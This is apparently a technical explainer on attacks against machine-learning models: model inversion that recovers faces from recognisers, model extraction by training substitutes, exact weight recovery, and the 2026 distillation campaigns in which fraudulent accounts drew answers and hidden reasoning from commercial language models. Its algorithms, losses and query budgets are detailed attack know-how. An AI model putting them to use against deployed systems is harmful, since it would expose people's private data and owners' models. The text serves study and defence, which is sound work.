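Here *y* is the target label, and *p_y*(*G*(*z*)) is the door network's confidence that the generated picture shows that person. The identity loss *L*_id has the same form as the loss used in training, but the attacker holds the network fixed and changes only *z*. The realism term *L*_prior is low when the discriminator scores the picture as realistic. The constant *λ* sets the balance between the two terms, and *ẑ* is the optimized code, which gives the reconstruction *G*(*ẑ*). Zhang and colleagues set *λ* to 100 and ran 1,500 steps from each of five random starts.

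The generator also cleans up the gradient. By the chain rule,

∇_*z* *L* = *J*ᵀ ∇_*x* *L*,

where *J* records how each number in the picture changes when each entry of *z* changes. Any part of the pixel gradient that does not correspond to a change from one generated face to another drops out of this product.

On the three networks where the pixel search had scored about 0%, GMI reached attack accuracies of 28%, 44% and 46%. A random guess among 1,000 people would be right 0.1% of the time. Faces generated from public data alone, without using the target networks, looked realistic but scored 0%, so the identities in the GMI pictures came from the networks under attack.

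Partial information about the target makes the attack much stronger. When the attacker also had a photograph with the centre of the face blocked out, accuracy rose to between 78% and 82%, compared with 34% for filling in the gap using public data alone.

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, an attacker can estimate private features better when the model's predictions depend more strongly on them. This is because a network can recognise employee 212 only if it has learned what distinguishes that face, which is the information the attacker wants. In their experiments, more accurate networks were also generally easier to invert.

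### The Plug and Play Attack

GMI has practical drawbacks. Its generator is tuned to one target network, because training rewards it for producing faces that the target can tell apart. The attack also works less well when the public photographs differ in style from the private ones. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf et al., 2022) instead uses a ready-made generator, which an attacker can download once and use against many networks. The method, usually abbreviated PPA, has three stages.

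PPA begins by drawing about 2,000 random codes and keeping the 200 whose faces score highest for the target person. It then optimises these codes, cropping each generated picture at random before passing it to the target network, so a face that scores well only in one exact framing gains little. Finally, PPA applies 100 further random crops to each result and keeps the 50 pictures with the highest average score. This last stage is useful because the target network gives nearly all the results a score close to 1, including the bad ones, but the scores of the bad ones fall sharply when the picture changes.

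PPA also replaces the identity loss. With the usual loss, the gradient with respect to the target's raw score is *p_y* − 1. At a confidence of 0.99 this is only −0.01, so the search almost stops, even if the face still looks wrong. Struppek and colleagues used a distance from hyperbolic geometry instead, the Poincaré distance:

*d*(*u*, *v*) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖*u* − *v*‖² / [(1 − ‖*u*‖²)(1 − ‖*v*‖²)] ).

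The vector *u* contains the network's raw scores, divided by the sum of their absolute values. The vector *v* has 0.9999 in the target's position and 0 elsewhere. The denominator shrinks towards zero as *u* approaches *v*, which keeps the gradient large at high confidence.

Against a network trained to recognise actors from the FaceScrub dataset, PPA reached 88% attack accuracy and GMI reached 13%. GMI did much worse here than in its own paper, probably in part because the public photographs differed more from the private ones. PPA took about five minutes on one graphics card to produce 200 pictures.

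Struppek and colleagues then removed parts of PPA one at a time, on a different network where the full attack reached 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 76% with the usual loss and to 80% without the final selection. Adding a realism term like GMI's reduced it to 79%. Such a term pulls pictures towards the style of the public photographs, and a good generator already keeps them realistic without it.

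The choice of public data still matters. With a generator trained on faces from works of art, accuracy stayed at 73–80% on FaceScrub but fell to 31–40% on CelebA, another set of celebrity photographs.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks mostly refine this search. AlignMI (Peng et al., 2025) makes many slightly altered copies of the current picture and averages their gradients. Averaging partly cancels the noise in the gradients and keeps the directions they share. This improved on several of the best existing attacks without any extra training.

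Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, changed only the loss and the step size of PPA. They made the initial steps ten times larger and tried two losses. One was the ordinary loss that PPA had abandoned. The other sets an impossible target for the confidence scores. Instead of 1 for the intended person and 0 for everyone else, it uses

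*q_y* = 1.05 − 0.05/*C* for the intended person and *q_j* = −0.05/*C* for each of the others,

where *C* is the number of people. The gradient with respect to the target's raw score becomes *p_y* − *q_y*. For the door's 500 employees, this is about −0.06 at a confidence of 0.99, six times the usual value, and it never reaches zero because no confidence can exceed 1.

The stronger of the new attack's two versions raised attack accuracy from 82.3% to 96.9% on an undefended FaceScrub network and from 45.9% to 69.5% on CelebA. The generator and target networks were the same throughout, so the earlier figures had understated how much these networks leak. Many published defences also looked weaker under the new attack. The scores depended on the choice of evaluation classifier.

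Results from different papers are hard to compare, even when the attack has the same name, so comparisons within one paper are more reliable. Standard PPA scored 82.3% in this study against a common type of network trained on FaceScrub. Struppek and colleagues had reported 92.7% for the same type of network and dataset, and Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured 85.9% in *Confidently Wrong*.

*Confidently Wrong* also traces the search, which starts from random codes that produce strangers' faces. On an ordinary network, the confidence for the target person is high only in a small region around that person's face, so the picture gets closer to the real photographs as the confidence rises. Some defences work by breaking this link between confidence and resemblance.

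### Working without the gradient

All the generative attacks above assume white-box access. With black-box access, the attacker has to replace the gradient with information from queries.

If the service returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by finite differences. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart tested this on images in 2015. On their simplest network, the attack took about a minute and produced pictures that looked identical to the white-box ones. On the deeper networks, each gradient required about 20,600 queries at 70 milliseconds each, or 24 minutes. They estimated that a single reconstruction, which needs thousands of steps, would take 50 to 80 days.

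A generator also reduces the number of queries needed. If *z* has 128 entries, a one-sided estimate of the gradient with respect to *z* takes 129 queries, compared with 12,289 for a 64×64 colour image. The eigenface method in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* similarly searches over combinations of a limited set of basic face patterns. Fang and colleagues describe heuristic searches that need no gradient, in which the attacker proposes new candidates and uses the returned scores to decide which to pursue.

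An attacker can also train a decoder, a network that runs in the opposite direction from the target. The attacker sends many public pictures to the service, records the scores and trains the decoder to reconstruct each picture from its scores. The trained decoder can then reconstruct a picture in a single pass. However, it requires a full list of scores, so it best suits an attacker who has seen the target's output for a private picture.

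*Robust Privacy* summarises a method by Kahla and co-authors for attackers who can see only the network's labels. The method makes small changes to the input and uses the resulting label changes to estimate which direction to search. At the door, an attacker could start with a generated face that the network already labels "employee 212" and query slightly altered versions of it. Some of them will lose the label. Moving away from those takes the search deeper into the region that the network associates with employee 212, where the faces are likely to be more typical of that person. The attacker can also train a substitute model on the labels and invert that instead, as in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023).

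When Struppek and colleagues published PPA in 2022, they considered it an open question whether inversion could give meaningful results without gradients. Kahla and co-authors have since shown that inversion is possible with labels alone.

### A typical face or a training photograph

Struppek and colleagues write that their attack does not aim to recreate the original training data. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) likewise describes the goal as producing images semantically similar to the class identities. A sceptic could conclude that inversion reveals nothing private, because the attacker gets a picture of what the network has learned about a category, much like the harmless class images that Simonyan and colleagues produced in 2013.

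For many categories, model inversion doesn't threaten privacy. If a network distinguishes cats from dogs, inverting the label "cat" produces a picture of a typical cat, which reveals nothing private about the owners of the cats in the training photographs. Struppek and colleagues ran PPA on networks that classify dog breeds and reached attack accuracies of 92% to 95%, about as high as for faces, but noted that this probably carries no privacy risk. Attack accuracy shows only that the picture belongs to the right class. Similarly, in a test by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, GMI reached 71% on chest X-rays sorted by disease, but a typical X-ray for a disease doesn't identify any patient.

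The door network is different because each class is one person. All the training pictures for the label "employee 212" show the same face, so a typical picture for that label shows that employee. The attacker can then recognise the person in the street without recovering a particular photograph. The harm is greatest when the label is only a staff number and the company keeps the names secret, since the attack then connects a number to a face. The harm is smaller if the company already publishes staff portraits with their numbers.

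The objection still limits what an attacker can conclude from a reconstruction. A classifier only has to learn enough about employee 212 to tell them apart from the other 499. It might rely on the eyes and eyebrows and ignore the chin, and the generator would then add a plausible chin learned from public photographs. Struppek and colleagues show three generated faces that the target network assigns to the same person with scores near 1, although none of them shares that person's characteristic features. PPA's final selection removes many such failures, but the attacker has no real photograph to check the remaining images against. Clothing, background and expression are also likely to come from the generator. A successful attack on the door network therefore leaks a likeness of the employee with some invented details, and seldom a copy of an archive photograph.

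### What differential privacy promises

The protection that differential privacy gives a single record has an exact form. A randomised training procedure *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D₁* and *D₂* that differ in at most one record, and for any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D₁*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e^ε* · Pr[*M*(*D₂*) ∈ *S*].

A smaller *ε* gives a stronger guarantee. At *ε* = 0.1, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11. At *ε* = 5, the maximum factor is about 148.

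Differential privacy directly limits membership inference, because it makes a model trained with a given photograph hard to distinguish from one trained without it. It does not guarantee that facts shared by many records stay hidden, and it does not stop an attacker from inferring something about a person from a general pattern, such as the link between the VKORC1 gene and warfarin dose.

In practice, the added noise can still obstruct inversion. When Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues fitted private versions of their regression with *ε* at or below 1, the attack did no better on training patients than on others, though its advantage on training patients returned at *ε* = 5 and above. At *ε* = 1 it predicted VKORC1 only 5 points better than guessing. But in simulated clinical trials, doses from models with *ε* of 5 or less raised the risk of death and other serious outcomes by up to 26% relative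 to standard care. No setting they tested both protected the genotype and gave safe doses.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues found that differential privacy protected neural networks less. They had trouble training a useful face recogniser with it, so they used handwritten digits. GMI still extracted private information at *ε* = 0.1, and tightening *ε* from 1 to 0.1 made the attack slightly more successful. They argue that the noise hides individual images but leaves the general features of a class intact, and may even encourage the network to learn them. The experiment shows that class-level features survive the noise, but not that an attacker can recover one person's handwriting, because many people wrote the images of each digit. In the door's face recogniser, each class is one employee, so the class-level features are those of that employee's face.

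The company could try to protect whole employees instead of single photographs. A guarantee of *ε* per photograph weakens to *nε* for a person with *n* photographs in the training data. With *ε* = 1 and 20 photographs per employee, the bound for each employee is *e*²⁰, or about 485 million, which guarantees almost nothing. To get a small *ε* per employee, the company would need a network that behaves almost the same whether or not its training data include employee 212, and such a network could not reliably recognise that employee at the door.

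## Model extraction by training a copy

An attacker may want to copy the network at the door rather than recover the faces it has learned. A rival supplier could copy it to avoid the cost of building one, and a burglar could copy it to practise fooling it at home. The most widely studied method of model extraction is to train a substitute model on the target's outputs.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

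*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes attackers by motive. Some want a product without paying for the data and training. Others want a copy to study in private before they attack the original. These motives call for different kinds of copy, and the paper defines three goals. Here *f* is the target model, *f̂* is the copy and *y* is the correct answer for an input *x*.

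| Goal | Measure or condition | A successful copy of the door network |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Share of inputs with *f̂*(*x*) = *y* | Names employees about as reliably as the original, but may confuse different people |
| Fidelity | Share of inputs with *f̂*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) | Gives the same name as the original, even when that name is wrong |
| Functional equivalence | *f̂*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every possible *x* | Gives the same output for any picture, including random noise |

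Suppose the door network names 90% of visitors correctly and a copy agrees with it on 95% of the same pictures. The two differ on the remaining 5%. If the original was right about all of those, the copy is wrong about them and its accuracy is 85%. If the original was wrong about all of them and the copy is right, the copy's accuracy is 95%. In general,

|accuracy(*f̂*) − accuracy(*f*)| ≤ 1 − fidelity.

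A high-fidelity copy must be about as accurate as the original, but an equally accurate copy can still give different answers. If two networks are each 90% accurate but make their mistakes on different pictures, they agree on only 80% of them. A rival supplier would welcome a copy that corrected some of the original's mistakes, but a burglar looking for a face that the door's recognition system misidentifies needs a copy that makes the same mistakes.

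Even a functionally equivalent copy can have different parameters from the original. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights and bias feeding into such a unit and halving every weight leading out of it leaves the network's behavior unchanged, so an attacker cannot distinguish the two versions by querying them.

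Making a functionally equivalent copy can also take an infeasible number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks with 3*k* units that respond to only a tiny fraction of inputs. An attacker needs on the order of *pᵏ* queries to find one of those inputs, where *p* is the number of values each input can take. With 8-bit pixels and only 30 units, that is 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴ queries. They designed these networks to be hard to extract, but an attacker can recover some small ordinary networks by solving for the weights directly.

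### Stolen files and authorised distillation

An intruder who copies a network's parameter file from the computer that runs it gets the exact network without sending any queries. Encryption and access control protect against this theft but not against extraction by training a copy, because the attacker then uses the service much as a customer would.

Authorised distillation uses the same kind of training with the owner's consent. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of adapting a model to the life sciences. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025), a review of 47 papers on stealing image classifiers, notes that distillation commonly assumes the user has white-box access to the large model and has its training data, as the owner would. An outsider can use only the methods that need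 just the finished model's outputs.

### How an attacker trains the substitute

Against the door network, the attack would go as follows:

1. The attacker collects pictures and chooses a first batch of queries.
2. The attacker sends them to the service and records the answers.
3. The attacker trains a substitute to give the same answers.
4. The attacker uses the substitute to choose more informative queries, and repeats the process until the copy stops improving or the budget runs out.

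The third step usually minimises the loss

*L* = −Σₓ Σₖ *fₖ*(*x*) log *f̂ₖ*(*x*),

where *fₖ*(*x*) is the confidence that the target gives to employee *k* for picture *x*. If the service returns only a name, *fₖ*(*x*) is 1 for that employee and 0 for the other 499. The substitute does not need the target's architecture, although *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites evidence that knowing it raises fidelity. An attacker can also start from a network that someone else has already trained on public images.

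Jagielski and colleagues tried this on a classifier with 193 million parameters, which its developers had trained on 1 billion Instagram pictures. It correctly classified 84.2% of test pictures from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 categories. The attacker had ImageNet's training pictures without their labels and sent a tenth of them, about 130,000, to the target. The attacker also used the remaining pictures to train the substitute to recognise how far each had been rotated, which requires no outputs from the target.

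The best copy reached 64.5% accuracy. Training the same way on ImageNet's own labels gave 62.5%, so the target's answers were more useful for training than the ordinary labels. The copy was still almost 20 points less accurate than the target. When the attacker sent all 1.3 million pictures, the copy's top five answers included the right category for 94.3% of test pictures, compared with 97.2% for the target.

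On easier tasks, the researchers got much closer with far fewer queries. They used MixMatch, a technique in which the substitute also trains on its own guesses for pictures the attacker has not sent as queries. The table gives the accuracy of copies of two classifiers, one for photographed house numbers (SVHN) and one for ten kinds of animal and vehicle (CIFAR-10).

| Target | Accuracy of the target | Queries | Copy trained only on the answers | Copy trained with MixMatch |
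|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 97.36% | 250 | 79.25% | 95.82% |
| SVHN | 97.36% | 4,000 | 94.25% | 97.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.75% | 250 | 53.35% | 87.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.75% | 4,000 | 86.51% | 93.29% |

With MixMatch, 250 queries produced a better copy than 4,000 queries without it. But the attacker in these tests already had the target's training images and lacked only their labels. For the door system, that would mean having the company's archive of staff photographs. An attacker with only public photographs of strangers would probably need more queries.

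### Natural, chosen and synthetic queries

In Knockoff Nets, an attack that Orekondy and co-authors published in 2019, the attacker sends the target natural photographs that can be unrelated to its task. An attacker at the door could send holiday photos and pictures of dogs. The network has to distribute its confidence over the 500 employees for any picture, so even its scores for a dog reveal a little about how it separates one employee from another. The small network in Hinton and colleagues' digit experiment learned about 3s in the same way.

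An attacker who queries a face-recognition model with pictures of dogs is still testing it on inputs that matter little for recognising faces. Public photographs of strangers would probably work better. Oliynyk and colleagues call such pictures problem-domain data, because they suit the task but don't come from the target's own dataset. They think this may be the most practical setting for attacks on image classifiers, and found that researchers had studied it least.

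An attacker with more pictures than queries can choose actively, sending the ones whose answers should teach the substitute most. A common rule is to prefer pictures about which the substitute is unsure, as measured by the entropy of its scores:

*H*(*x*) = −Σₖ *f̂ₖ*(*x*) log *f̂ₖ*(*x*).

If the substitute divides its confidence equally between two employees, the entropy is 0.69. If it assigns 0.99 to one and 0.01 to the other, the entropy is about 0.06, and the query would probably waste money. The rule works poorly at the start, when the substitute has had too little training for its confidence to show which queries would be useful. Jagielski and colleagues regard active choice and MixMatch-style training as complementary, because active choice selects better queries and MixMatch-style training makes better use of each answer.

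In data-free extraction, the attacker has no photographs and trains a generator *G* to invent the queries. The generator looks for pictures on which the target and the substitute disagree, while the substitute learns to remove the disagreement:

min over *f̂*, max over *G*, of the average of *d*( *f*(*G*(*z*)), *f̂*(*G*(*z*)) ),

where *z* is a random code and *d* measures the difference between two sets of scores. To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how the target's scores would change if the picture changed slightly. With black-box access, this takes extra queries for finite differences, so data-free attacks tend to need the most queries. The name can also mislead. Oliynyk and colleagues found that some "data-free" attacks use real photographs to train the generator, or rely on a public generator that somebody else trained on them.

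### What the queries cost

The attacks in the 47 papers have query budgets from under 10,000 to over a million. If the door service charged $1 per 1,000 pictures, 4,000 queries would cost $4, 130,000 would cost $130 and 1.3 million would cost $1,300. The attacker also has to pay to train the substitute. For comparison, Jagielski and colleagues mention a Google model from about 2019 that required $61,000 of hardware per training run, not counting data or failed designs.

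The number of queries alone is a poor measure of how hard a model is to copy. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a query budget is only a maximum, and the copy may have stopped improving long before the attacker reached it. They suggest relating the number of queries to the size of the target or of its training set. For the system at the door, the 4,000 queries that nearly reproduced the house-number classifier would be only eight pictures per employee.

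Label-only access should slow extraction down, because each answer contains less information, but the effect may be modest. In the ImageNet experiment, a larger substitute trained on 130,000 pictures without the rotation exercise. Its top five answers included the right category for 84.8% of test pictures when the service returned all 1,000 confidence scores, and for 85.0% when the service returned only the five highest, so hiding the other 995 gave no protection. With ImageNet's single labels, it reached 83.5%. Those labels did not come from the target, so the last figure is only a rough guide to how much accuracy an attacker would lose with label-only access. About half of the papers that Oliynyk and colleagues review test attacks that use only labels.

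### Why copies disagree with the original

Randomness in training limits a copy's fidelity. A network starts from random parameters and sees its training pictures in random order, and the rounding on a graphics card can vary between runs. Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, by repeatedly training copies on the same answers from a target. The copies agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, 67.1% of adversarial examples and 60.2% of pictures made of random noise. Fixing the starting parameters and the order of the pictures raised these figures only to 93.7%, 73.6% and 65.7%.

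The researchers conclude that even an attacker with the target's exact training set could not get past about 93.4% fidelity by training. That limit is specific to this dataset, on which networks were about 90% accurate; their MixMatch copies of the house-number classifier reached 97.6%. The drop on unusual inputs is probably the more general result. The recorded answers don't determine how the copy should classify a picture unlike any that the attacker sent, so its output there depends on chance. A copied door network would likely agree with the original on clear photographs of employees and disagree on strange ones, which are the pictures that matter to someone trying to fool the camera.

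### How far published results compare

The figures above all come from one paper because results from different papers can rarely be compared. Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks by three things the attacker may know: the kind of data, the kind of output and whether the architecture is the same. This gives 24 combinations, and they argue that only attacks within the same combination can be compared fairly. A quarter of the combinations had no attacks, and no combination had more than 11 papers. Only a few papers stated explicitly what their attacker knew, and some of those described experiments that did not match the statement.

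The measures also differ, and none appears in all 47 papers. Twelve papers report transferability, the share of adversarial examples made on the copy that also fool the target, but the size of the changes they allowed to the pictures ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. Larger changes make a high score easier to reach and may affect the score more than the quality of the copy does. The tasks also vary little, with 38 papers using CIFAR-10. Ranking natural, actively chosen and synthetic queries by success rate would therefore mostly reflect differences in experimental set-up.

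### Defences

The company could alter the confidence scores before returning them. It might report 0.91 instead of 0.97 and rearrange the small scores, but leave the top name unchanged so that the door still works. The substitute would then learn from misleading scores. However, this would also harm customers who rely on the scores, and an attacker can ignore the scores and train on the names alone. The company could corrupt the names only by returning wrong ones, which would make the door misidentify people.

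This defence has more options with language models because a question usually has many acceptable answers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Kolter, 2025) presents a way to choose words so that the text looks normal to a reader but is ineffective for training another model. The method moderately reduces the quality of the text for all customers, including honest ones.

Query monitoring is meant to identify customers who behave like attackers. It should flag an account that sends 10,000 face images a day to a face-recognition door with 500 users, or one that sends images of noise. Ordinary photographs sent slowly, or through many accounts, are much harder to detect. Stricter checks also inconvenience legitimate users. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, describes this as a trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use.

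Watermarking doesn't prevent copying but may help to prove it. The company could train its network to give arbitrary names to 20 unusual pictures that it keeps secret, and later test a suspected copy on them. If an unrelated network matched each name with a probability of 1 in 500, independently of the others, its chance of matching five or more of the 20 would be about 5 in 10 billion. Five matches would therefore be good evidence of copying, even if the rest of the watermark had disappeared.

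All of it may disappear, though. If an attacker never sends anything resembling the secret pictures, the copy is unlikely to learn them, and further training can erase what it did learn. The company also needs access to the suspected network. Proof of copying may also be of little use in court. Oliynyk and colleagues write that current law protects models as trade secrets, and that an owner has no legal means of protecting a model after it leaks.

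### The campaigns against language models

For language models, "distillation" now covers other methods besides matching a large model's probabilities. LawAI, a group that publishes legal commentary on AI, explains that a developer may train a model on a stronger model's answers or written reasoning, or use the stronger model to judge the weaker one's attempts. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests "synthetic data" as a better description. The developer usually wants the new model to be accurate at tasks such as writing code, and doesn't need it to repeat the original's mistakes.

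In February 2026, OpenAI told US lawmakers that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests concentrated on coding, using software tools and step-by-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

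Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation by industry partners. It has not published this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in how readers interpret the figures. Its safety argument, that a copy may acquire a model's dangerous abilities without the developer's restrictions, does not depend on the exact figures.

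The US government took up the accusation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that a White House memorandum of 23 April described deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese AI companies. It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies say that the six companies extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process and generate) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They recommend monitoring for unusual patterns of use, sharing information between companies and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers.

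Anthropic says that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The agencies go further in their advisory, describing distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies date R1 to early 2025 in the same advisory. Later versions of R1 and V3 might explain part of the mismatch.

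OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September, describes attempts to obtain protected reasoning, the model's internal record of how it worked through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. The operators did not break the company's encryption or get into a database. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI first noticed activity on 1 July, saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it says it fully disrupted the operation.

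OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all of the activity was related. Newspapers and websites reported this more broadly as an accusation against Moonshot, as in Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the link and declined to provide any, citing security.

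In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* set out a defense combining model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's own tests the success rate of attempts to extract protected reasoning fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI has been banning thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. O’Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

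### The replies, and how much distillation explains

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, science adviser to President Trump, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's model Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied on X that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in a record 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports the exchange. China also rejected the charge, saying its AI sector had progressed independently (*Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, The News International, 2026).

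Xian was not speaking officially for the company, but the dates are evidence against the idea that most of K3's ability came from Fable 5. Two weeks is too short to train a large model from scratch, though it may be long enough to add Fable's answers in a last round of training. The dates also don't rebut Anthropic's earlier charge, which concerned older versions of Claude. The agencies repeated the claim about Fable 5 and K3 in September.

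Some independent writers accept that distillation happens but doubt that it explains much of Chinese progress. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls data from the leading models an efficient way to get a new model started on reasoning, but far from the main cause of that progress. Its author expects that losing access would not greatly hamper the Chinese companies. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, adds that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are now good enough to serve as teachers, so a developer can distil one of those instead of Claude or GPT.

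The size of the effect remains uncertain. OpenAI found that student models trained on exact reasoning did better on cybersecurity tests than those trained on summaries. This suggests that the hidden reasoning is worth protecting, but it doesn't establish how much of any Chinese model came from it. The number of exchanges doesn't establish that either, since 16 million answers could be decisive for one skill and irrelevant to another. A direct test would train the same model with and without the answers from American models, but only the accused companies could run it on their own models.

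### Whether "theft" is the right word

Kratsios described distillation as stealing, and Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, called Moonshot's alleged conduct a "heist". Researchers used the term "model stealing" long before these remarks, and it is a standard name for extraction. The term reflects a real loss, because the owner paid for data, failed experiments and training, and a competitor obtains some of the result for the price of the queries.

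The comparison fails in other ways. The owner still has the model and was paid for many of the answers. Shen quotes AI experts who point out that a model's output is not under copyright. Using that output to train a rival may break the terms of service, but breaking a contract is not usually theft.

Nathan Lambert, who has built open models at the research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that AI companies' terms generally forbid customers to build competing models from their models' answers, but that companies have hardly ever enforced this rule. Ai2 trained its own models partly on the answers of closed ones. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he replied, "Partly." Calling this practice theft would implicate a good part of the industry, including some American companies.

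Lambert would instead call the conduct of the accused companies "jailbreaking or abuse", because he objects to the means of access. He fears that the term "distillation attack" will discredit distillation, an ordinary technique, and lead to rules that hurt Western academics and small companies more than Chinese ones. Looking at the means of access separates acts that the word "theft" groups together. If a rival of the door company buys 130,000 answers under its own name and trains on them, it has broken a contract. If it opens accounts under false names after the company has refused to sell to it, it has also deceived the seller. If it obtains information that the service was built to withhold, such as protected reasoning, it has taken something it did not buy.

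US trade-secret law makes a similar distinction. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 counts misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret, but not reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it functions. Training on answers bought openly looks more like reverse engineering, while using false accounts and extracting hidden reasoning come closer to what people ordinarily mean by theft. Most of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported seem to fall between the two, because the service gave its ordinary answers, but to customers who had lied about who they were. If Anthropic's description of those customers is right, "unauthorised copying by deception" would be a more accurate term than "theft".

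## Exact recovery of a network's weights

A substitute trained on the door network's recorded answers only approximates it, and randomness in training keeps the two from agreeing on every input. An attacker can sometimes avoid this limitation by treating each answer as an equation in the door network's parameters and solving for them.

### Solving for the parameters of a simple model

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this with logistic regression, a model that turns one weighted sum into a probability *p*. The log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), recover the weighted sum from the probability. Suppose a model has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and its hidden formula is

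log-odds = 2*a* − *b* + 0.5.

The attacker sends three queries:

| Query (*a*, *b*) | Probability returned | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 |

The first answer gives the constant, 0.5. The second answer is 2 higher than the first, so the weight of *a* is 2. The third is 1 lower than the first, so the weight of *b* is −1. A model with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 parameters, so recovering them takes *d* + 1 queries, however much data the owner used to train it. In the tests by Tramèr and colleagues, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 at Google's prices.

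Networks with a hidden layer are harder to recover exactly because the equations are no longer linear. A numerical solver may return parameters that fit most of the answers but are not the original ones. For a network with 2,225 parameters, Tramèr and colleagues needed 11,125 queries to get an approximation that agreed with the target on 99.96% of test inputs.

### Kinks in a ReLU network

Networks built from ReLU units allow a more exact method, because the graph of such a unit is two straight lines that meet at a kink. Take a network with one input and one unit:

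*f*(*x*) = 3 · max(0, 2*x* − 4).

The output is zero up to *x* = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. To find the kink, the attacker measures the value and slope at two distant points. At *x* = 0 both are zero, and at *x* = 5 the value is 18 and the slope is 6. The lines through these points with the measured slopes cross at *x* = 2. If a query there returns the predicted value, zero, the attacker has found the only kink between the two points. Otherwise there are more kinks, and the attacker divides the interval and searches each part.

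The slope and the position of the kink determine the function but not the weights. For example, rescaling the same unit to 6 · max(0, *x* − 2) leaves its output unchanged for every *x*. An attacker also can't recover the order of the units within a layer, but doesn't need the original scaling or order to make a working copy.

A unit's sign does matter, and the kink alone may not reveal it. In a larger network, other units add their own slopes, and

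3 · max(0, 2*x* − 4) = 3 · max(0, 4 − 2*x*) + 6*x* − 12.

The unit on the left switches on as *x* rises past 2, and the one on the right switches off. Both have a kink at 2 where the slope changes by 6. They differ only by the straight line 6*x* − 12, which the rest of the network could supply, so the attacker has to find out separately on which side of the kink the unit is active.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

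In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) extended this idea to deeper networks. They compared the weights to a cipher's secret key, which a codebreaker tries to recover by choosing messages and studying their encryptions. Unlike cipher designers, who plan for such attacks, designers of neural networks mainly want accurate answers.

Their attack starts by searching along random lines through the input space for kinks. At a kink *x** that belongs to a first-layer unit, the attacker moves a small distance *ε* in both directions along each input *i* and computes

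*f*(*x** + *ε eᵢ*) + *f*(*x** − *ε eᵢ*) − 2*f*(*x**) = *ε c* |*aᵢ*|.

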